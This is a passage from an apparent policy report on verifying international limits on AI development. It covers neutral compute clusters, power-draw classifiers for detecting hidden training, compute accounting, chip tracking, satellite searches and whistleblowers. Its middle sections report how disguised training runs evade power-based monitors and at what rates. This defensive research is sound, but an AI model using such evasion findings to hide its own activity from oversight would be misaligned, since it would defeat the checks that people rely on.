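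For a check, B sends the cluster the records that A selected, encrypted so that only the cluster's machines can read them. A sends its secret tests. As in the confidential tests of a model, both sides approve the program beforehand and only a "pass" or "fail" leaves the cluster. The machines then delete everything else.

A "fail" result with no explanation could start a serious dispute without either side knowing what went wrong. For such cases, Harack and colleagues suggest sending in human assessors, who would see limited material and send out one yes-or-no judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from a distance. Because the assessors would remember what they had seen, they might afterwards have to accept a ban on working for AI companies, or even years of isolation. Letting the program report which check had failed would be much simpler, and with eight checks it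 would reveal only three more bits.

The choice of chips is difficult too. The easiest way to reproduce B's work exactly is to use the same kind of chip as B, but A may not trust that chip, especially if a company in B's country designed it. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could convert its code to run on A's chips, so that A could compare the results. A could also imitate B's chips in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated the computing overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would work only for very small samples.

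The cluster can be much smaller than the data centre it checks. Suppose B's run of 10^25 FLOP took 10,000 chips a month, and B divided the record into 10,000 segments, each covering a little over four minutes of the run. A cluster of 400 similar chips would need about 1.8 hours to rerun each segment, so it could do the 60 reruns of the earlier example in four and a half days, or 300 in about three weeks. The 400 chips are 0.4% of the 100,000 that B owns. The cluster could not be far smaller, because training a model with a trillion weights can fill the memory of about 200 H100s.

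Security is a bigger obstacle than size. The cluster would hold B's most valuable models and A's most sensitive tests, making it an obvious target for every capable intelligence service. Harack and colleagues say construction could start immediately, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that all parties trust "a tall order". Cutting the cluster off from all networks would make theft harder, but would also make it harder for A and B to monitor the cluster from outside.

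### Cost and time compared with built-in features

Harack and colleagues think external devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. The devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so A and B could make them together in an older chip factory. The full scheme, with monitors in every relevant data centre and a neutral cluster, would take a few years. Ansari cites an estimate that new features built into AI chips would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread.

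FlexHEG could be built into new chips or added to existing ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with it built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in the most advanced AI development. They therefore prefer adding it to existing chips. They aim for large-scale use by 2027 so that it can go into the data centres now being planned, which leaves very little time.

Adding monitors would probably also be far cheaper than replacing chips. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. On those four million chips, 2% would be $2.4 billion and 20% would be $24 billion. Nobody knows yet whether a secure enclosure can meet these targets. One monitor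 per chip would also mean installing millions of devices. One per rack would require far fewer, if A could accept a larger margin of error.

The gateway would be the cheapest to try. A demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and the gateway would work with the chips B already has. The two sides could also install gateways before agreeing where to put a trusted cluster. A would collect commitments from the first day, and B would have to keep its records until there was somewhere to check them.

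## Power measurements and accounting for chip time

A secret job with a very short output could get past the network monitors, but it would still use electricity. A can measure a chip's power draw with a sensor outside the chip, where B's software cannot change the reading. A can then try to work out from the readings what the chip was doing and how much work it did.

Workload classification means inferring what kind of task a chip is doing from signals like this. Harack and colleagues considered it very hard in 2025. Three studies in 2026 had more success, but all of them worked with single chips or small groups of chips.

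### Why training draws power differently

To produce a token, a model passes data through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. Training starts with a forward pass too, followed by a backward pass that works out how each weight should change and an optimiser update that changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times the computation and energy of just running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a developer can shift this energy use around in time but can avoid it only by giving up the weight changes, without which the model would not learn.

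The optimiser update is the easiest part of training to recognise because the power draw dips briefly. The chip's arithmetic circuits are busy during the forward and backward passes, but during the update they mostly wait for numbers to arrive from memory. Inference has no optimiser update, and its power draw follows a different pattern because the chip processes a prompt in one burst of arithmetic and then generates the reply token by token, with more waiting for memory.

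One suitable sensor is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that clamps around the cables supplying the chip. When the current changes, so does its magnetic field, which produces a small voltage in the coil. The coil does not respond to a steady current, so it shows how the power draw fluctuates but not its overall level. A needs physical access to each server to fit one, and must then make sure that nobody moves it.

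### Recognising training

In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari tested how much A could learn from the counters already built into Nvidia's chips, without any new sensor. They recorded nine signals once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They then used a classifier made of many decision trees to distinguish training from other work. It classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches correctly and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

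They then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier still detected at least 99.6% of training that ran on several chips at once when the disguise was new to it. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection fell to 43–87%. The first figure matters more to A because large training runs always use many chips, but the biggest machine in the study had only eight chips.

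B's own software reads these counters, so Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the chip protects the counters from tampering and signs the readings. A would then have to trust the chip again.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) instead used a Rogowski coil clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The sensor took ten million readings a second, but the classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many, so A could probably use cheaper equipment.

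They made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways. Each time, they trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the other. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the remaining one only 48–88% of the time, but this rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that looks for the dip during the optimiser update. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so B would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time for the same result.

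### Checking the signal against the declaration

To build such a classifier, A must collect recordings of training, including disguised training, and the classifier may miss any disguise that is not in the collection. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had described, which needs no examples of training. A records the signal while B's chips do their declared work, then watches for any signal that does not fit the recording.

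Kimpson used a Rogowski coil to record 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200. The declared work was generating replies, reading prompts and sitting idle. A detector trained only on recordings of this work scored how unusual each five-second window was. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of their windows exceeded.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings that it had not learned from. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong, so that a single odd window would not trigger it. It detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically three seconds after the training began, and raised one false alarm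 during 8.8 hours of declared work.

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that the chip is doing something B did not declare, whereas a classifier's alarm means that the work resembles training. The monitor therefore also went off almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

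This approach demands more of B, which must declare every kind of work the chips do, including sitting idle. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all prompt reading. But classifiers can fail on honest work too. Kimpson rebuilt the version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier that had learned from disguised training, using their published recordings, and it labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training.

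The experiment used a single chip running a model of only 168 million weights. A company that serves many models to millions of customers would have far more to declare, and nobody knows yet how many recordings A would need. The experiment also didn't test disguises designed to defeat this detector.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor uses the recordings of declared work as its reference, so its accuracy depends on them. If they are incomplete, A will usually notice. When Kimpson's reference covered only the generation of replies, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. A nearly constant alarm is useless for monitoring, but A can at least infer from it that something is wrong with the reference.

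A reference can also fail without any sign. Suppose B's chips do some training while A is recording what it believes is declared work. If the detector learns from those recordings, it will treat training as normal. If A uses them to set the threshold, the threshold will be too high for training to exceed. In both cases the monitor misses hidden training and raises no extra alarms on declared work, so A sees what it would see if B were honest.

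This can happen even if nobody cheats. In one of Kimpson's tests, the detector was trained only on reply generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. The detector scored idle time as so unusual that the threshold rose far above its proper level. The monitor then raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes.

A should therefore control the recording, with inspectors present to make sure that the chips do only the declared work. It should also record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A can then test the monitor by running training that both sides know about. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, so this test would have exposed it. The test training has to be hard to detect, because a slightly corrupted monitor may still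 flag obvious training. Kimpson points out that inspectors who compare a nuclear warhead with a reference item have a similar problem, since they first have to establish that the reference item is genuine.

### False alarms across thousands of chips

If the rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held for each of 10,000 chips, A would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour. No inspectorate could investigate them all, and a real violation would be easy to overlook among them.

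The rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. By the usual statistics for rare events, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. The alarm also came while the chip was idle. Only about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours were declared inference. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate for inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip.

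A could ignore isolated alarms. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds and the chips raise them independently, only about three of the 10,000 chips will be giving a false alarm at any moment. A hidden training run would set off alarms on all of its chips together. A could investigate only when at least 100 chips are in alarm at once. It would miss little by doing so, because 100 H100s would need about eight years for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

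The weak point is the assumption that false alarms on different chips are independent. When B updates its software or starts serving a new model, the signal may change on every chip on the same day, and A would get thousands of false alarms at once. B could declare such changes in advance and let A record the new work first, but someone needs to test this on a real cluster before A can rely on it.

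### One meter for a whole site

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes putting a single meter on the power supply of the whole data centre. When thousands of chips train one model, they all stop computing about once a second to exchange results, and power draw falls by roughly 30% during the pause. Chips that serve customers have no common rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

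The rhythm of a real training run drifts, for instance when one chip overheats and the others have to wait for it, so a test that looks for a fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes. The meter can be simple, since it needs only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

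In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. At one site, that would mean about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence from a whole day reduced the rate to about 0.1% per day, or one false alarm every two or three years. The best disguise found escaped this day-long test in 13% of runs. In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

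These figures look much better than 1,100 false alarms an hour, but they come from simulated data. The simulation of training follows published measurements. The researchers had to devise their own model of inference, which they have not compared with measurements from a real data centre. Some harmless work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, draws power in a similar rhythm. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw to protect the electricity grid would also weaken the signal, unless A put its meter between that equipment and the chips.

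If the agreement permits small training runs, A also needs to know how much computation a run uses. The meter may show that B is training something, but it cannot show whether the run is below the compute threshold.

### Estimating the amount of work from energy

A can't reliably calculate the total number of operations from an electricity meter, because the energy per operation varies a great deal. It depends on how many digits the chip uses for each number, and even on which numbers it multiplies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations.

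They calculated an upper limit on the hidden computation that a perfect power meter could fail to rule out if A had also confirmed B's declared work and its number format. The limit was 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in that format. It can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. The limit assumes the worst case for each uncertain quantity, and B may not be able to achieve all of these at once. In an actual test, they hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

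A could narrow the range by rerunning some of the declared work and measuring the energy it takes, which would bring the limit down to 0.34. A would also need to know the clock speed of B's chip, and there is currently no reliable way to observe that from outside. If A further assumes that any hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the real language-model computation that was measured, the limit drops to 0.071. One more assumption, about the power a chip uses apart from its computing, lowers it to 0.059.

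So even under the most favourable assumptions, a power meter leaves almost 6% of one chip's capacity unexplained. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim the same figure would hold for a whole data centre, where B can also choose how to divide the work among its chips.

Power readings are much better at showing whether a chip is doing any work at all. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in their measurements, and a busy one draws about 370. If B claims that 7,000 of its chips were switched on but unused last month, A can check that with an ordinary power meter.

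### Adding up chip time

Compute accounting takes a more direct route. A starts from what B's chips could have done and checks that B's declared tasks account for all of it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes the amount and allocation of computing among the things that the board considers verifiable now or in the near future. The basic formula is

computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

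Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. They never reach 100% because they spend some of their time waiting for data. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them do

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second,

and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If A cannot account for 5% of those chips, the missing 5,000 would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days at the same utilisation. If A could reduce the unexplained share to 1%, the same run would take more than nine months. The precision required therefore depends on the compute threshold. An error of 5% would be far too large for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but acceptable for one of 10^26, since a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take 5,000 chips more than a year and a half.

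Utilisation is the hardest of the four quantities to check. If B's chips run at 40% but B reports 35%, the unreported computation over a year is about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for sixteen runs of 10^25 FLOP each. A can test B's figure by rerunning part of a declared task on similar chips in a trusted cluster and timing it. If the task finishes much faster there than B's records show, A should ask whether B's chips were also doing other work.

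Most companies also own a mixture of chips, so the accounts need a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so by peak speed it counts as roughly a third of an H100. The A100 can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit whole numbers. The two sides have to agree on the conversion rates and the number format before they start counting.

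They must also agree on what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties, along with making the rules hard to game without discouraging responsible risk management. For example, if a developer uses one model to write training data for another, someone has to decide whether that computation counts toward the second model's total. If it does not, the developer could leave much of the computation behind the second model out of its total.

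### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed current proposal for such accounts comes from people who want AI companies to slow down. Lifland (2026) makes it in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that nearly every limit on AI development needs this kind of check, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. He reports medium confidence in these arguments.

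A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described the procedure.

1. The company logs every task its chips perform. Each entry gives the chip type, the chip-hours used, the time and the person or account responsible. For research it also identifies the code and data. For inference it identifies the model and usually includes the text, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not keep it. Entries also point to related entries, so an auditor can follow a research job to the other jobs it started.
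2. The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit and sorts the tasks by whether they make AI more capable, using both AI and human reviewers. It estimates separately how much computing capacity stood idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. An outside auditor verifies the published figures.

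In one example, a company spends 64% of its computing on research that makes its models more capable and 19% on serving customers, while 7% is idle. The rest goes to filters that screen for misuse, to other research, and to customer conversations that the company later uses for training.

Lifland says auditors must confirm both that the computing they can see follows the published figures and that the company has no computing they cannot see. For the first task, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects that the company says do not make AI more capable, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they use. If projects using 10% of that computing were in the wrong category, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If they used 2%, the sample would include one only 45% of the time. Auditors must also be able to recognise a wrongly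 labelled project from its description.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic procedure would not withstand strong pressure to cheat. They claim that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, but auditors would have to try those measures on a real company to check that figure. The figure also depends on a definition that they admit is hard to make precise, since much research makes AI both safer and more capable. They worry particularly about mislabeled research and about work a company does on someone else's chips, because neither requires an outright lie.

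If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing, a company that reports using 20% for research on more capable models might actually be using 26%. A check that could miss this much would still be useful for a rule meant to slow companies down. A compute threshold requires a stricter check, because 6% of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 48 days.

The scheme was also designed for a government supervising its own companies. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where a false statement would have legal consequences, starting with the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise starts with rules for American companies and recommends moving to an international arrangement if feasible. Between rival states, legal penalties would deter false reporting much less, because B's government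 could order its companies to falsify their logs and protect them afterwards. A would have to treat the logs as B's declaration and check samples of them by the other methods, including power measurements for chips that B reports as idle.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, argues that totals like these, such as total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, are too coarse on their own to stop covert development. It calls for evidence about each task, which network taps are meant to collect. The two kinds of evidence work well together, because A can use records of individual tasks to check whether an entry in B's log is true, and can add up the entries to see whether any chip time is missing. But chips that B has never declared will not appear in the log or on any meter, so A has to look for them separately.

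## Finding chips and data centres that were not declared

To find chips that B has not declared, A can follow them from the factories that make them or search for the buildings where they run. Scher and Thiergart think following the chips is more reliable, because few companies make the chips, while secret data centres may be hard to spot and several small ones can train a model together. In practice, A would do both and also rely on people who know what B is doing.

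### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip begins as a pattern that a lithography machine prints on a silicon wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC's factories produce almost all of these chips. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes from three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC also does most of this packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative of similar scale.

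Inspectors can count chips and record their serial numbers at the packaging plant, because every finished chip passes through it. A can then compare the count with the number of memory stacks that the memory makers delivered. Suppose the plant reports a million H100s in a year. Each H100 carries five stacks, so the plant should have used about five million. If the memory makers delivered 5.5 million, the extra 500,000 would be enough for another 100,000 chips. Some stacks are wasted in production, so A would need to know the normal scrap rate before drawing conclusions.

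After packaging, the chips go to a server builder and then to a data centre. Commercial records are less helpful at this stage. *AI Chip Owners*, a public estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, relies mainly on revenue, which chip companies record when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server builder, and the chips may not be in use in a data centre until months later.

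An agreement would therefore need its own record of each handover. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier check the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, with the help of video cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. If 1% of the registered chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them, as in the search for altered chips. The verifier could check some chips' locations by signal delay instead of visiting them.

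Koopmanschap and Barten expect that this kind of tracking would be enough to control new chips today. If it failed, governments could stop production, since only a handful of plants are involved. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. But they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. This matters because China makes some AI chips itself, including Huawei's Ascend line, without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

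### Chips already sold

Tracking new chips does not show where existing ones are. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for the existing stock from Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. About 3.4 million belonged to other owners, some of them small companies that Epoch could name and some unknown. Epoch had located the buildings for only about three million chips, or 15% of the total.

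The low figure for buildings is less worrying given that Epoch was searching only for large sites and that a government can require known owners to say where their chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power it tracked at the end of 2025, so declarations from those five would account for most of it.

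Chips with no known owner are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s at 40% utilisation could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours.

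These are also estimates of sales, and nobody has counted the chips themselves. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. The figure for China excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, domestic production and computing that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. A second estimate, based on how much computing China's AI companies seem to need, came to 2.8 million, though its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. A and B would have to settle on a starting count before an agreement began, and they would need the manufacturers' sales ledgers for that.

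### What smuggling shows

Smugglers have already moved many AI chips past American export controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips within about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

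If the smuggled chips were H100s, even the lowest yearly estimate would be enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. If the United States cannot tell whether smugglers moved 10,000 chips or 300,000 in a year, it cannot closely estimate the most that China could do with them.

Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for diverted chips in customs and financial records. A government might notice that a country was importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres could use, or ask banks to report unusually large purchases of specialised hardware. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme is a precedent, in which officials check the buyers of exported military equipment before and after shipment. But Ansari points out that export controls by themselves do not enable a government to detect diversion through a third country.

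Smuggling under an agreement could also be harder to detect than smuggling today. The traders in these cases had to hide from the authorities of every country whose laws they broke, but if B's government wanted the chips, its customs officers could help bring them in.

### What is visible from outside

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* combined satellite images of one site in Nebraska with regulatory filings and a model for calculating power from cooling equipment. It estimated that the computers there could draw 237 megawatts (MW) and had the capacity of 199,000 H100s.

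A site of that size is easy to recognise, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. The figures in the table come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Very: only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
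| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The view that detection is reliable above 10 MW and doubtful below it rests largely on a single 2025 study. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 50%, and intelligence agencies presumably have better images and methods, so the real boundary could be lower than 10 MW.

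It could also be higher, because someone first has to look in the right place. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that its researchers may never hear of some data centres below 100 MW, which could together provide a significant amount of computing. Twenty unnoticed sites of 50 MW each could hold a million H100s.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because heat is difficult to mask, though they acknowledge that a state could take steps to conceal it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is deliberately hiding its data centres, the state checking on it cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Because sites can be hidden, Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification. They add that hiding a site would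 probably cost more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal it.

Electricity records offer a second way to search. A data centre draws a large, steady amount of power, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. The local utility will certainly notice a customer drawing 10 MW, but may not know what the power is for. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size in the world. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of about 75 MW.

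Smaller loads are much harder to pick out. Ansari cites 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022 with 176 billion weights. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what a mid-sized business with a lot of refrigeration might use.

Only B has the electricity records unless A's spies can get them, and they do not cover a data centre that generates its own power, as more companies now plan to do. The records are most useful alongside satellite images. If images would miss a site 40% of the time and electricity records would miss it 50% of the time, both would miss it only 20% of the time. This assumes that the two failures are independent, but a state that hides a site well will try to make both methods fail together.

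### A shrinking target

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a task that needs 10,000 chips today will need

10,000 / g^t

of the same chips after t years. With a threefold improvement each year, that is about 3,300 chips after one year and 1,100 after two. A site that satellites would probably have recognised at first would by then look like a hotel or a supermarket from above.

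Estimates of the yearly factor vary. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months since 2012, a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 a year, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the current figure was about four.

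After two years, the task would need about 3,500 chips at the slowest of these three rates, 1,250 at the middle one and 625 at Amodei's. The range from Ho and colleagues is roughly 360 to 3,000. All these estimates are nearly two years old or older, and two of them rest on data from 2023 or earlier, so they may not reflect the recent shift to reinforcement learning. Even at the slowest rate, the task would need fewer than 1,000 chips in less than five years.

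The chips are also becoming more efficient. Epoch's figures for Omaha work out to about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt today and 2,300 in its projection for the third quarter of 2028. At that density, the 1,100 H100-equivalents in the example would need less than half a megawatt, compared with 10 MW for the same task two years earlier.

B could also divide the work between sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. A would then have more sites to look for, but each would be harder to find. Suppose A has a 95% chance of detecting a site with 10,000 chips but a 10% chance of detecting one with 1,000. If B uses ten small sites, A's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If A's chance of detecting each small site is 3%, its chance of finding at least one falls to 26%. One discovery may still be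 enough to start a wider investigation, because the sites have to exchange data and probably share suppliers and staff.

Some proposed agreements would cover far smaller groups of chips than satellites can find. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring above a capacity equal to 16 H100s, about 1/600 of the size at which detection from space is thought reliable. Such a treaty would have to rely on chip tracking and human sources.

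Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Reliable tracking of new chips would make the search much easier, because A would have to find only the chips B already had when the agreement began. A would still need to find those quickly. If the same chips could do three times as much each year, 10,000 chips that A missed could do after two years what takes 90,000 today.

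### Inspections on short notice

In a routine inspection, A's inspectors visit a declared data centre, count the chips and check that none have left since the last visit. They can also look for a hidden data centre inside the declared one. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their plans, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. A's inspectors could also visit chip factories to find out how many chips they make, and AI companies to interview staff and examine training records.

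If A has evidence that B has an undeclared site at a particular place, A may demand a challenge inspection. Under the draft treaty, credible information about dangerous AI activities would be enough to justify one. Officials could watch the site while the inspectors travelled there, and search the people and vehicles leaving it.

Watching the exits is necessary because chips are easy to move. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each. Together they weigh about 160 tonnes, or eight or nine large lorry loads. Disconnecting the servers would take longer than driving them away, but with a few days' warning B could probably remove everything important from the building.

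States may also be reluctant to use this right. The Chemical Weapons Convention has provided for challenge inspections since 1997, and no member asked for one in the first 25 years. A request amounts to a public accusation, which is embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state can respond with a request of its own. To make requests less insulting, A and B could agree on a small yearly quota of challenge inspections that either side could use without giving a reason.

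### Whistleblowers

A large AI project involves many people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The developers' lists generally leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres, supply the chips and electricity, or handle the contracts. Those people may be the most useful witnesses to a hidden data centre.

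*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what leads people to speak out, using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four in five of these were managers, executives or other mid-level staff. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a factor in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats.

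Most of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is encouraging, but half reported first to someone inside their own organisation. In a secret government project, an engineer who takes a concern to a manager may be warning the people who ordered the violation. More than 80% of the whistleblowers eventually reported to someone outside, but an engineer who has already gone to a manager might never get the chance.

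The sample probably makes whistleblowing look easier than it is. Beri and Baker point out that it includes only successful, well-known cases and provides little information about people who kept quiet. Nearly three quarters of the cases happened in the United States, where a whistleblower can usually find a lawyer and a newspaper. Someone who exposed a state secret in China would face much greater danger, as would an American who revealed a classified military programme to China.

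For these reasons, Baker and colleagues want regular contact between the verifier and B's staff. B would send selected employees to talk without surveillance in an office that A had secured. All visits would last equally long, so that B could not identify an informant by the length of the conversation. Employees could use a supervised computer to read B's declarations about their own work and say whether they were true, without showing the declarations to A. An engineer who knew nothing of a violation might still notice that a declaration was wrong.

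Whistleblowers would also need different rewards and protection from those in ordinary programmes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and in one case three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. A state that breaks an agreement may never pay a fine, so the parties would have to fund rewards in advance. Witnesses and their families might also need asylum. The draft treaty extends protection to relatives and close associates, cancels any confidentiality contract that would prevent a report, and makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation in itself.

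### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can also reveal a violation that nobody intends to disclose. Inspectors might ask ten engineers separately what they worked on last month, then compare the answers with each other and with B's records. A large group would find it hard to tell the same false story in detail. Baker and colleagues propose restricting the questions to agreed subjects, so that A could not use the interviews to learn B's technical secrets.

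*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends funding research to improve lie detectors and using them on researchers and officials who might know about secret projects. Baker and colleagues accept that a more reliable detector would strengthen interviews but do not recommend developing one, because governments could abuse it.

Current tests would also produce too many false accusations. Suppose a test were right 85% of the time, and 20 of B's 10,000 AI staff knew about a secret project. It would flag 17 of the 20 and about 1,500 innocent people.

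National intelligence services can recruit agents, intercept messages and break into computers without B's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from governments rather than through its own work. They also argue that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations.

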